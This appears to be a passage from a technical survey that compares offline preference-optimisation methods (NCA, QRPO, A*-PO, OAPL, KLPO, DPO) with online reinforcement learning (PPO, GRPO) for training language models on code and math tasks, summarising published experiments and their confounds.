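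If the dataset has several scored responses to each prompt, the developer can estimate Z(x) by averaging e^(r/α) over them, where α plays the role of beta in the objective. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* builds two losses on this estimate. Both give each of the K responses a weight equal to its share of the total:

$$w_i=\frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\alpha}}$$

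The first loss, NCA, comes from a guessing game in which a response comes either from the optimal policy or from the reference model, and the task is to tell which. For the K responses to one prompt, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NCA}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big(w_i\log\sigma(m_i)+\tfrac1K\log\sigma(-m_i)\Big)$$

where m_i is the log-ratio of response i, which in practice the developer also multiplies by a tunable constant. The first term raises m_i and the second lowers it, and they balance when the response is K·w_i times as likely as under the reference model. For four programs that score 1, 0, 0 and 0, with α at 0.5, the targets are 2.84 for the passing program and 0.385 for the others. These match the optimal policy exactly because a quarter of this group passes, just like the reference model's programs overall. A lucky group with two passes would give 1.76 and 0.24. If all four programs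 tie, every target is 1, so the loss holds their probabilities where they are.

The second loss, InfoNCA, is a classification among the K responses, with the weights w_i as soft labels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{InfoNCA}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}w_i\log\frac{e^{m_i}}{\sum_j e^{m_j}}$$

Adding the same amount to every m_i leaves this loss unchanged, so InfoNCA, like a pairwise loss, determines only the ratios between the responses' probabilities. With K = 2, InfoNCA is the soft-label version of DPO described earlier. The label for a passing program against a failing one is 0.88 when α = 0.5 and 0.99995 when α = 0.1. As α approaches zero, the label of the higher-scoring response approaches 1, however small the gap in scores, and the loss becomes the DPO loss, −log σ(m_w − m_l).

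The experiments compare training on scores with training on pairs drawn from the same data. UltraFeedback has about 64,000 prompts with four responses each, which GPT-4 scored from 0 to 10. To prepare it for DPO, researchers usually keep the best response and a random one of the other three. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on the full scores, on these pairs, and on larger sets of pairs. The first two columns use GPT-4 as the judge, and the last uses human judges.

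| Training | MT-Bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval wins | Preferred to DPO on one pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one pair per prompt | 7.34 | 90.6% | – |
| DPO, best against each of the others | 7.22 | 91.6% | 58.1% |
| DPO, all six pairs | 7.38 | 90.3% | 48.1% |
| InfoNCA, four scores | 7.63 | 92.4% | 56.9% |
| NCA, four scores | 7.52 | 90.3% | 59.4% |

The scored data helped only modestly, and part of the gain came from having more responses. When the researchers trained InfoNCA and NCA on two, three and four responses per prompt, the average over both benchmarks rose from 81.9 to 82.4 to 83.5 out of 100. Human judges also rated DPO with three pairs about as highly as InfoNCA. The estimate of Z(x) assumes that the reference model wrote the responses, but various other models wrote those in UltraFeedback.

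NCA's larger advantage appeared on UltraInteract, a dataset without scores that pairs better and worse solutions to reasoning problems. On eight reasoning, coding and mathematics benchmarks, DPO lowered the average of a larger Mistral model (8×7B) from 56.3% to 50.1%, while the pairwise version of NCA raised it to 57.9%. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, DPO lowered the model's score from 61.0% to 47.6%, while NCA raised it to 62.8%. The probability of the preferred responses fell under DPO and rose under NCA, and *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* proposes this as the reason for the difference. So some of the benefit of a pointwise loss comes from giving each response its own target, even when the label is only "better" or "worse".

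### QRPO: a reward with a known partition function

Z(x) depends only on how the reference model's rewards are distributed, so it needs no estimating if that distribution is the same for every prompt. QRPO arranges this by replacing each score with its rank. The quantile reward of a response is the share of the reference model's own responses to the prompt that score no higher:

$$R_q(x,y)=\Pr_{y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)}\big(r(x,y')\le r(x,y)\big)$$

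If ties are rare, the reference model's quantile rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, because 30% of its responses are by definition in the bottom 30%. The partition function is then an integral with a simple answer, the same for every prompt:

$$Z_q=\int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt=\beta\left(e^{1/\beta}-1\right)$$

The loss is the squared difference between the two sides of the optimality formula, averaged over stored responses:

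$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{QRPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left(R_q(x,y)-\beta\log Z_q-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right)^2$$

When beta is 0.1, Z_q is 0.1 × (e¹⁰ − 1), or about 2,203. The break-even quantile is then 0.1 × ln 2,203, or about 0.77, so only the top 23% of the reference model's responses should become more likely.

| Quantile of the response | Target log-ratio | Change in probability |
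|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2.70 | 15 times less likely |
| 0.77 | 0 | unchanged |
| 0.9 | +1.30 | 3.7 times more likely |
| 1.0 | +2.30 | 10 times more likely |

These targets avoid the problem of pairing two good programs, because a program that ranks near the top gains probability even when the dataset also contains a perfect one. The targets are also finite, so the loss penalises a policy for overshooting them. Matrenok and colleagues interpret the optimal policy as roughly equivalent to sampling 1/β + 1 responses and keeping the best, which is 11 responses when β = 0.1.

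Before training, the developer estimates the stored response's quantile by sampling n responses to each prompt from the reference model, scoring them, and counting how many score no higher than the stored response. This estimate introduces a new source of noise. With 20 samples and a true quantile of 0.9, its standard error is 0.067, and an error of that size changes the target probability by a factor of about two at a beta of 0.1. This is still far less noise than in a direct estimate of Z(x) from continuous scores. The samples can also serve as training data, so generating them need not be extra work.

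The number of samples worth drawing depends on which model generated the training responses. In Matrenok and colleagues' tests, performance kept improving with more samples when the reference model generated the responses. When a stronger model generated them, one to three samples were enough, because most of the responses ranked near the top anyway.

Even with finite targets, training can shift probability in unintended ways. In a chat dataset where the preferred responses had an average quantile of 0.91 and the rejected ones 0.45, preferred responses became more likely and rejected ones less likely at a beta of 0.1, as expected with a break-even quantile of 0.77. At betas of 0.01 and below, both became less likely because the break-even quantile rises to 0.95 or higher. Yet QRPO's best chat results on the Llama model came at betas of 0.001 and below. At these values, training mostly moves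 probability away from stored responses, and improvement depends on the network moving it somewhere better. Matrenok and colleagues saw such runs improve quickly and then deteriorate sharply, and they advise against using such a small beta for a model that must do many tasks.

### QRPO and DPO on LeetCode problems

In QRPO's coding experiment, Matrenok and colleagues scored each program by the fraction of tests it passed. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with instruction training but no preference training or reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned it on correct solutions to about 2,600 LeetCode problems, then sampled 20 programs for each problem and ran up to 100 tests on each program. For DPO, REBEL and SimPO (a variant of DPO that has no reference model and adjusts for length), they split the 20 programs into ten random pairs. For QRPO, they used the same programs one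 at a time. They tried nine combinations of learning rate and beta for each method and chose the best using a validation set of about 110 problems.

| Model | Average test fraction, test set |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.9% |
| After fine-tuning on correct solutions | 18.8% |
| SimPO | 22.3% |
| REBEL | 26.1% |
| DPO | 30.2% |
| QRPO | 32.7% |

DPO achieved about four fifths of QRPO's improvement, although it used only the information about which program in each pair scored higher. QRPO's remaining 2.5-point advantage is uncertain. The two methods scored almost the same on the validation problems (31.7% for DPO and 31.6% for QRPO), and the test set has only about 110 problems. Matrenok and colleagues also trained each configuration only once, so their error bars reflect repeated sampling from one trained model, not differences between training runs.

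Using more score information didn't always give a better result either. REBEL scored 4 points lower than DPO, even though it trains on the difference between the fractions of tests the two responses passed, which is more information than DPO uses. Something else about the losses or their settings evidently mattered at least as much.

QRPO's best beta was 0.01, which puts the break-even quantile at 0.954. If 20 programs all have different scores, the best has a quantile of 1, the second best 0.95 and the third 0.90. QRPO's target is then to make the best program 100 times more likely and the other 19 less likely. This leaves much of the detail in the test fractions unused, which I suspect is why the gap to DPO is small.

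The table has no PPO or GRPO runs, so it can't show how QRPO compares with online reinforcement learning. Matrenok and colleagues list that comparison, and the effect of training QRPO on fresh samples, as open questions.

On open-ended chat, where a reward model called ArmoRM supplied the scores, QRPO's advantage over DPO varied by model. After training on UltraFeedback, the Llama model won 49.8% of length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 comparisons with QRPO and 39.4% with DPO. A Mistral model won 38.8% with either method.

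### Scores and length bias

Preference-trained models often learn to write longer answers whether or not the extra length helps. To test for this, Matrenok and colleagues compared each answer's implied reward, β log(π/π_ref), with its length relative to the reference model's answers to the same prompt. Longer answers had higher implied rewards under DPO and SimPO. This trend was much weaker under QRPO and REBEL, although all four methods learned from the same reward model.

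SimPO's answers were shorter than DPO's on average, but the trend among them was just as strong. REBEL also uses pairs, so the likely cause is discarding the scores rather than comparing answers in pairs. ArmoRM's developers trained its scores to counteract length bias, and Matrenok and colleagues conjecture that reducing the scores to a winner and a loser discards that correction. This could happen when two answers are nearly tied. If a long answer scores 0.01 more than a short one, REBEL learns a difference of 0.01, while DPO learns only that the long answer is better.

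The comparison uses each method's best model, and these models differ in beta as well as in loss, so some of the difference in results may come from how far each model moved from the reference model. The same mechanism would apply to unit tests only if longer programs scored slightly higher, and this experiment did not measure whether they do.

### Pass-or-fail rewards

QRPO's formula for Z_q fails for a pass-or-fail verifier because almost all responses tie. If the reference model passes 25% of the time, every failing program has a quantile of 0.75 and every passing one a quantile of 1. At a beta of 0.1, the loss's target would make passing programs 10 times as likely as under the reference model and failing ones 0.82 times as likely, so the probabilities would add up to 3.1 instead of 1. Scoring programs by the fraction of tests they pass can cause the same problem, since several programs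 often pass all the tests or none.

Matrenok and colleagues derive a corrected partition function for rewards with fewer than about ten possible values, using the observed frequency of each value. For this problem, it gives multipliers of 3.2 and 0.26 and a target pass rate of 80%. They did not test this version. They used the fraction of tests passed as the reward, partly because the continuous formula requires many possible values. The other reason was that LeetCode's tests include ambiguous edge cases, so under an all-or-nothing reward one arguable failure would turn a score of 0.99 into 0.

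The correction makes the probabilities add up to 1, but the gap between the quantile rewards for a pass and a fail now equals the pass rate, which is a weakness on hard problems. If the reference model solves a problem 2% of the time, the gap is 0.02, and the optimal policy at a beta of 0.1 solves it only 2.4% of the time. With the original reward of 1 or 0 and the same beta, it would solve it 99.8% of the time. A smaller beta, or a further transformation that stretches the top of the scale, could compensate for the small gap. But there is little reason to use quantiles with a pass-or-fail reward, because its break-even reward depends only on the pass rate, which the developer can estimate by sampling.

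A*-PO, from *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025), takes this direct route. Before training, the developer draws many responses to each prompt from the reference model and estimates

$$\hat V^*(x)=\beta\log\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{r(x,y_i)/\beta}$$

Training then minimises the same squared loss as DRO, with this fixed estimate in place of the value network. The estimate approaches the best reward in the sample as beta shrinks towards zero, and the average reward as beta grows. For rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, it is 0.86 at a beta of 0.1 and 0.48 at a beta of 0.5.

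A single failure is informative if the developer knows the break-even reward. At a pass rate of 2% and a beta of 0.1, the break-even reward is 0.61, so a failing program should become about 440 times less likely. But the developer needs at least one success for a useful estimate of this reward. There is a 67% chance that twenty attempts at such a problem all fail, in which case the estimate is zero and the loss doesn't make the failing programs more or less likely.

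A*-PO is only partly offline. After the estimation stage, it trains on one response per prompt sampled from the current policy, whereas GRPO samples a group. The squared loss has the same optimum whichever model generated the responses, so in principle A*-PO could train on stored responses instead.

*LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell and colleagues, 2026) applies this in a method called OAPL. OAPL copies the policy into a sampler, which writes a group of responses to each prompt, and estimates the break-even reward separately from each group. The policy then trains on these responses with the squared loss, using the sampler as the reference model. After a set number of updates, the developer copies the new policy into the sampler and discards the old data.

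In OAPL's coding runs, the policy was up to 400 updates ahead of the sampler. OAPL matched or beat DeepCoder, a public model trained with GRPO, on the LiveCodeBench benchmark with about a third as many generated programs. It also outperformed a GRPO baseline on three sets of competition mathematics problems, as measured by the average of the best accuracies from three runs. These results are good evidence that a regression on scores can learn from quite old samples when a verifier supplies the reward. They don't show that one fixed dataset is enough, because OAPL still refreshes its samples and updates the reference model each time.

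### Policy gradients on stored responses

A developer can also keep the update rule of PPO or GRPO and correct for the age of the data. The standard correction, importance sampling, weights each stored response by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the model that generated it. The weighted gradient equals the online gradient on average, but the ratios become extreme for long responses. If every token in a 1,000-token response has become 1% more likely, the ratio for the whole response is about 21,000, and that one response dominates the batch.

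Most practical methods therefore limit the ratios and accept some bias. PPO and GRPO clip them token by token, and other variants drop tokens or whole responses that have drifted too far. Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR), a 2025 method that Matrenok and colleagues describe as promising, truncates the ratios. Ritter and colleagues object that such fixes have mostly been tuned to GRPO's loss and may not work with other losses. They add that clipping has no effect on the first update from a batch, because every ratio is still 1, so a single large step can take the policy too far.

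DRO, A*-PO and OAPL drop the ratio altogether. Their gradient looks like a policy gradient with the break-even reward subtracted and a penalty on the squared log-ratio, but it needs an accurate V*(x) in return. Zhang shows what this number consists of. If μ is the model that wrote the responses and also serves as the reference, then

$$V^*(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\,r(x,y)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mu\,\|\,\pi^*\big)$$

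In the coding example, the average reward is 0.25 and the KL term is 0.5 × 0.454 = 0.23, so the break-even reward is their sum, 0.48. Zhang's method, KLPO, replaces the unknown optimal policy in the KL term with the policy being trained. This term is zero at the start of training, so subtracting only the average reward, as GRPO does, is correct at that point. As the policy moves away from the stored data, the average reward alone becomes too low a threshold, and training wrongly raises the probability of mediocre responses.

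One response isn't enough to determine either the average reward or the divergence over whole responses. KLPO avoids this problem by working token by token. At each position, it gets the KL term by comparing the two models' probabilities for the next token, which requires no further responses, and it derives the rest of the gradient from the final reward. One stored response per prompt is therefore enough, even when a tool's output varies. However, the developer must have logged enough of the old model's token probabilities to estimate the KL term, and the token-level optimum generally differs from the response-level optimum that DRO and OAPL target.

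### What a developer still has to sample

These methods have different requirements, but they all need the reference model's probability for each stored response. Computing it takes one pass through the model and doesn't require generating new text.

| Method | What it uses of the score | Source of the break-even reward | Sampling required |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | Good or bad | One reference point per batch | None |
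| DRO | The score | A second network | None |
| NCA | The score | The K responses to the prompt | None if the data already hold several responses per prompt |
| QRPO | Its rank | A formula | Reference samples before training (1 to 20 per prompt in the tests) |
| A*-PO | The score | Many reference samples | Reference samples before training, then one fresh response at a time |
| OAPL | The score | Each group of samples | A new set of groups at every refresh |

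The distinction matters when the verifier is no longer available. After Perspective closes, a developer with a log of comments and their scores can still train on it with KTO or DRO, but can use QRPO only if they drew and scored the reference samples beforehand. Ranking an old Perspective score against another classifier's scores would give a meaningless quantile unless the two scales matched. Rescoring the whole log with the new classifier would solve this.

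## Experiments with code execution: stored pairs against online reinforcement learning

DPO and online reinforcement learning can be compared directly by using unit tests to supply the judgements for both. QRPO's LeetCode experiment used tests but compared only offline methods. The best-known comparison that includes an online method is by Xu and colleagues. Their theorem about responses outside the data gives a reason to expect problems with DPO.

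### PPO and DPO on competition problems

Xu and colleagues trained Code Llama models on APPS, a set of programming problems at introductory, interview and competition level. In PPO, a program received a reward of 10 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. For what they call iterative DPO, they sampled five programs per problem and used the same tests to label them. If none passed, they used a correct solution from the dataset as the preferred response.

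The experiments also used CodeContests, a harder problem set. For each CodeContests problem, the model writes 1,000 programs, filters them using the public tests in the problem description, and submits ten to the hidden tests. The table shows the percentage of problems that the 34-billion-parameter model solved. On APPS, it had five attempts per problem.

| Training | APPS introductory | APPS interview | APPS competition | CodeContests |
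|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 | 15.2 |
| DPO on the dataset's own pairs | – | – | – | 0.0 |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2 | 9.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| PPO | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 | 22.4 |

PPO more than doubled the share of competition problems solved, while both forms of DPO left the model worse than before. After one pass over the CodeContests pairs, the DPO model produced many meaningless fragments of code. Xu and colleagues stress that tests give nearly perfect feedback, so mislabelled pairs can't explain the failure. The loss, the source of the programs and the tuning are still possible explanations.

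### The loss, the data or the tuning

For plain DPO on CodeContests, both programs in each pair came from the dataset, so the model learned from programs it might never write. The data for iterative DPO had a similar problem. The fine-tuned 34B model solves 10.1% of interview problems and 3.9% of competition problems in five attempts. If the training problems are about as hard, at least nine in ten pairs at those levels had a dataset solution as the winner and one of the model's own programs as the loser. DPO can then lower its loss by learning to distinguish the dataset's programs from the model's, rather than correct programs from incorrect ones. On CodeContests the fine-tuned model solves 0.9% of problems in ten attempts, so the same method would take nearly every winner from the dataset.

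Another experiment by Xu and colleagues fits this explanation. They ran DPO and PPO on APPS with a 13B model, starting either from the pretrained model or from a version fine-tuned to be closer to the preference data. DPO solved 0.24% of problems when it started from the pretrained model and 12.8% when it started from the fine-tuned one. PPO, which trains on fresh samples, solved 13.8% and 15.1%.

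PPO's success also depended heavily on tuning. Xu and colleagues added three techniques to a basic version, one at a time, again with the 34B model on APPS:

| Training | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| PPO, batches of 64 | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| + normalised advantages | 38.1 | 11.4 | 4.6 |
| + large batches | 42.3 | 14.6 | 7.5 |
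| + a reference model that slowly follows the policy | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 |

Basic PPO did far worse than iterative DPO. Normalising the advantages only brought the model back to about its starting performance, and most of the gain came from the other two techniques. A comparison using only basic PPO would have suggested that DPO was the better method.

Xu and colleagues tuned DPO less than PPO. They tried several batch sizes and, at 13B, three values of beta, which barely changed the result. They stopped DPO after one pass over the data because performance had already deteriorated. They ran PPO for 16 passes, with the model writing new programs each time, and kept the checkpoint that did best on validation problems.

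Tuned PPO also did not help at every model size. At 7B it solved 29.4%, 7.6% and 2.4% of the problems at the three levels, slightly less than fine-tuning alone (30.0%, 7.8% and 2.8%) but more than iterative DPO (20.9%, 3.4% and 1.3%). The experiments show that carefully tuned PPO beats DPO trained on pairs whose winning programs mostly came from sources other than the model. They do not include a run in which DPO learns only from the model's own passing and failing programs.

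### Pairs from the model's own programs

Miao, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization*, built such pairs. They collected problems from sites such as LeetCode and Codeforces, sampled eight programs per problem from the model they were about to train, and ran the tests. For each problem they kept one passing and one failing program, both chosen at random, which gave about 3,000 pairs. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on the passing programs alone, which is called rejection fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at the first attempt on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python exercises.

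| Model | Benchmark | Before | Rejection fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQwen1.5 7B | HumanEval | 82.9 | 79.3 | 87.8 |
| | MBPP | 78.3 | 76.7 | 80.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | HumanEval | 76.8 | 76.8 | 78.7 |
| | MBPP | 74.3 | 71.7 | 76.5 |
| CodeLlama-Instruct 7B | HumanEval | 39.0 | 36.0 | 42.7 |
| | MBPP | 54.8 | 55.6 | 57.1 |

DPO raised all six scores, as well as the scores on stricter versions of both benchmarks, which have many more tests. Rejection fine-tuning lowered most of them, so the models evidently learned something from the failing programs. The individual gains are small, and the largest amounts to eight of HumanEval's 164 problems.

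To test whether it matters which model wrote the programs, Miao and colleagues swapped the pairs between two of the models. DeepSeek-Coder scored 76.5% on MBPP after training on its own pairs but 73.5% after training on CodeQwen's, which is below its starting score of 74.3%. The swap lowered CodeQwen's scores less, from 80.4% to 79.9% on MBPP and from 87.8% to 86.0% on HumanEval. The training loss and the type of label were the same with either set of pairs. This supports the view that the data caused much of DPO's failure on APPS, although HumanEval and MBPP are much easier than competition problems.

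Miao and colleagues also argue that DPO suits code better than PPO does, because hand-written rewards are too coarse. A common scheme gives −1 to any program that doesn't compile, whether it has one error or twenty. They show two incorrect programs that receive the same score under the rule but different scores from the DPO-trained model. But their training labels were only pass or fail, which is even coarser than the rule. Any finer distinction must come from how the network generalises, and a network trained with PPO also generalises. Because they did not run PPO, their experiment can't show which method suits code better.

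### A comparison on a newer model

The experiment closest to the missing run is in *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation* (2025), by Feng, Xu and colleagues on the Qwen team at Alibaba. They sampled 100 programs per problem from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct and formed 50,000 pairs for DPO. They also trained the same model on fresh samples with GRPO and with RLOO, a similar method that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others in its group and does not divide by the standard deviation.

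The aim was code that is both fast and correct. In the online runs, a program that failed a test scored 0, and a passing program scored between 1 and 2 depending on its speed relative to the other passing programs. DPO instead used pairs of correct and incorrect programs and pairs of fast and slow ones. In the table, "solved" is the percentage of problems solved at the first attempt. "Speed" is a rating of the programs against reference solutions, on a different scale for each benchmark.

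| Training | EvalPerf solved | EvalPerf speed | Mercury solved | Mercury speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5 | 77.6 | 77.2 | 74.8 |
| Fine-tuning on the fastest correct programs | 79.2 | 77.9 | 83.2 | 66.4 |
| DPO, correctness pairs only | 87.2 | 84.6 | 87.1 | 71.5 |
| DPO, half speed pairs | 81.9 | 87.6 | 85.5 | 72.2 |
| GRPO | 81.4 | 84.0 | 87.5 | 79.2 |
| RLOO | 82.5 | 82.0 | 89.9 | 76.0 |
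| DPO, then RLOO | 84.3 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 79.0 |

For correctness, the gap that Xu and colleagues found almost disappears. DPO on correctness pairs beat both online methods on EvalPerf, and on Mercury it came within half a point of GRPO and three points of RLOO. Sampling error on each score is about 4 points for EvalPerf, which has 109 problems, and 2 points for Mercury, which has 256, so none of these differences is clear.

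A gap remains for speed on Mercury, which has the harder problems. Both DPO runs in the table produced slower code than the untrained model, while both online runs produced faster code. Feng and colleagues attribute this to a lack of coverage, arguing that on hard problems the few correct programs among the model's samples tend to be slow brute-force solutions, so the stored data contain no fast algorithm to prefer. The size of the gap is uncertain, because another DPO model in the same work has a Mercury speed of 76.7, slightly better than RLOO's. The online runs also used a graded speed score, while DPO used only which program in a pair was faster, so fresh sampling may not explain the whole gap. This difference in feedback matters less for pass-or-fail correctness, where a pair keeps most of the information in a score.

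DPO followed by RLOO gave the most balanced result. DPO had already raised correctness, so the online stage could mainly improve speed, and that stage needed only samples generated by the improved model.

*Afterburner* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger online advantage with Qwen 2.5 3B. Its models revise a program several times, using measurements of the program's speed and memory use. After four rounds, the GRPO model solved 57.0% of problems and the DPO model 51.7%. On average, GRPO's code ran faster than 41% of human solutions, compared with 28% for DPO's. But DPO's pairs came from the dataset's human solutions, as on CodeContests. GRPO also started from a different checkpoint, fine-tuned on about 2,000 Gemini 2.5 Pro responses that reason before giving the code. The result therefore doesn't isolate the effect of online training.

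### Software-engineering agents

Generating fresh samples takes a lot of computation when agents repair real software. An attempt may involve dozens of steps in which the model reads files, edits them and runs commands, and each attempt needs its own working copy of the project. The usual benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from public code repositories. A repair counts as successful if the project's tests pass.

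Da, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-RLVR*, chose offline DPO for this reason. They trained Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct on 4,093 pairs of passing and failing attempts, drawn from 817 training tasks, and raised its score from 9.4% to 22.4%. Fine-tuning on passing attempts alone reached 20.8%. Each figure has a reported error of about 3.5 points, so the extra benefit of DPO is unclear. Da and colleagues expect online training to do better but did not try it.

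A later offline method, EntroPO, gained more from pairs. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization*, add a bonus for variety to the usual objective, which changes the optimal policy to

$$\pi^*(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)^{\gamma/\zeta}\,e^{r(x,y)/\zeta}$$

where γ is the strength of the KL penalty and ζ is γ plus the strength of the bonus. With no bonus, two passing repairs keep the ratio they had under the reference model. With Yu and colleagues' settings of 0.1 and 0.11, a repair that was 100 times as likely as another ends up 66 times as likely. The extra variety helps when a developer samples several repairs and picks the best.

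Qwen3-Coder-30B solved 37.7% of issues before training and 43.8% after imitating a teacher model's attempts. Further training with the paired version of EntroPO raised this to 49.8%, while a KTO version, which needs no pairs, raised it to 51.6%. Neither version was consistently ahead across the study's four models, so pairing mattered little once the tests had labelled each attempt as a pass or a fail.

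Yu and colleagues conclude that offline preference learning can be more effective than online reinforcement learning. With 16 attempts per issue and a selector to choose among them, their best run solved 60.4% of issues, compared with 58.8% for DeepSWE, which was trained online. However, DeepSWE started from a different model, Qwen3-32B, and the 1.6-point difference is only eight issues.

Other published scores are no easier to compare:

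- *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports 39.0% after rejection fine-tuning and more than 100 rounds of online training.
- *SWE-RL* (2025) reports 41.0% for a Llama 3 model trained online, but its reward measures similarity to the human repair and doesn't come from tests.
- *SWE-Dev* (2025) reports 36.6% for a 32B model, using offline reinforcement learning on stored attempts.

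Yu and colleagues' model scored 37.7% before training, more than the *SWE-Dev* model scored after training. Differences in the starting models and the agents' tools can easily outweigh the effect of the training method. None of these studies trains the same agent both offline and online, so it is still unclear which works better for agents.

### Problems that the model never solves

When every attempt at a problem fails, DPO has no pair to train on and GRPO has no training signal, so Xu and colleagues added solutions from the dataset.

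When their agent failed to fix an issue, Da and colleagues had a stronger model look at the correct repair and the error messages and write a hint, and the agent tried again with it. A successful second attempt became the preferred response, paired with a failure made without the hint. Hints raised the average number of successful attempts from 138 to 165 across the 817 tasks, and the score of the model trained on these pairs from 19.8% to 22.4%. When Da and colleagues added the hinted attempts to the imitation data used for fine-tuning, the fine-tuned model's score fell from 20.8% to 16.8%, perhaps because it had learned to rely on hints that it doesn't get at test time.

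Another approach is to make failures distinguishable. *Selective Left-Shift* (2026) deals with programming languages that are rare in training data, where most of an untrained model's programs have syntax errors and get nearly the same low reward. Fine-tuning the model before GRPO gets its programs to compile, so some pass more tests than others and GRPO can learn from the differences. This works only if the reward gives partial credit.

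The verifier's output often contains more than a score, such as an error message, which neither a preference pair nor a scalar reward would preserve. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) presents a method that trains on this execution feedback. With Qwen3-8B, the method reached 66.0% coding accuracy, against 63.9% for GRPO.

*Failed Rollouts Still Teach* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies code repair. The model receives a function's description and a faulty implementation, and must write a correct one. On repairs from HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, between 78% and 98% of GRPO's updates came from tied groups.

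The method first collects a bank of programs that have passed the tests for each training function, mostly written by the model itself. When a new attempt fails, it looks up the stored program that is the fewest token changes away from the attempt, ignoring formatting and variable names. It then trains the model to write that program, using the ordinary fine-tuning loss. The lookup needs no further test runs. In the online version, the failures come from the current policy, and successful attempts also serve as targets. The offline version uses the faulty programs in the training set and draws no samples during training. The table shows the percentage of new bugs repaired, with 400 test runs for each online method.

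| Model | Untrained | GRPO | Rejection fine-tuning | Nearest program, offline | Nearest program, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 12.0 | 15.6 | 24.7 | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 22.0 | 26.2 | 34.9 | 64.1 | 66.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.1 | 38.7 | 45.6 | 74.4 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.8 | 43.7 | – | 69.1 | 74.2 |

The offline version beat GRPO by at least 25 points and came within about 5 points of the online version. However, part of this success comes from memory, because only the bugs are new, not the functions, and a model can pass by reproducing a program stored in the bank. For Qwen3-14B, about half of the offline version's correct answers matched a stored program, compared with 29% for the online version.

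Tests on functions not used in training are more informative. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on faulty Tower of Hanoi programs and tested it on ten unrelated functions. The model repaired 31.7% of the bugs before training, 43.5% after GRPO, 57.5% after the offline version and 66.2% after the online version. Fresh samples therefore seem to help more with new functions than with familiar ones, although ten functions is a small test.

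GRPO also had a small budget here, with groups of four and 100 updates, whereas Feng and colleagues drew 64 programs per problem. Quadrupling the budget raised GRPO's score on the Hanoi programs from 41.9% to 68.3%. The nearest-program method still reached 93.6% with 230 test runs, including those used to build the bank.

Zhou and colleagues also tried adding a reference solution from the dataset to every GRPO group, so that no group consisted only of failures. Averaged over the four models, this ended 6 points below plain GRPO, and 9 of the 48 runs collapsed to zero accuracy. Stored programs from the model itself worked better than outside ones. On failed Hanoi attempts, the untrained model gave its own nearest program a log-probability of −0.26 per token, against −0.49 for the nearest program in a bank from other sources. For a 100-token program, this difference makes the model's own version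 about ten billion times as likely. Xu and colleagues' iterative DPO had a similarly unlikely target whenever a dataset solution replaced a missing success.

A failed attempt and its nearest correct program would also make a preference pair, but Zhou and colleagues did not test DPO on such pairs. Because the two programs are so similar, DPO would risk the likelihood displacement that Razin and colleagues describe. Fine-tuning on the correct program alone avoids this problem.

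The method still needs at least one correct program per function. In a harder test on MBPP+, the model's first samples included a correct program for only 39 of 103 training functions. After 400 test runs, Qwen3-1.7B repaired 52.1% of new bugs in those 39 functions, but 22.6% across all 103. If the bugs are spread evenly across functions, it repaired about 5% in the other 64. GRPO repaired 0.3% across all 103.

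## Experiments that vary how fresh the samples are

Most of the code experiments changed the loss, the source of the programs and the age of the data at once. Lanchantin and colleagues separated these factors by running the same DPO loss at several refresh intervals, and they also ran GRPO for comparison.

### Mathematics with a right-or-wrong checker

The starting model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the problems came from NuminaMath, a public collection with reference answers. About 261,000 problems remained after filtering, including 1,980 each for validation and testing. Each training step used a batch of 64 problems. DPO trained on one right and one wrong answer per problem, picked at random. It skipped roughly half of each batch because the answers to those problems were all right or all wrong.

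The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over 50 attempts at each problem. Math500 and AMC23 are sets of competition problems.

| Training | Updates between refreshes | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | never refreshed | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
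| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

On Math500, training DPO on fresh samples instead of stored ones raised its score by 5 points, while replacing online DPO with GRPO changed the score by less than a point. The pattern was the same on the other two test sets. So with a binary checker, most of offline DPO's deficit against GRPO came from its stale samples rather than its use of pairs.

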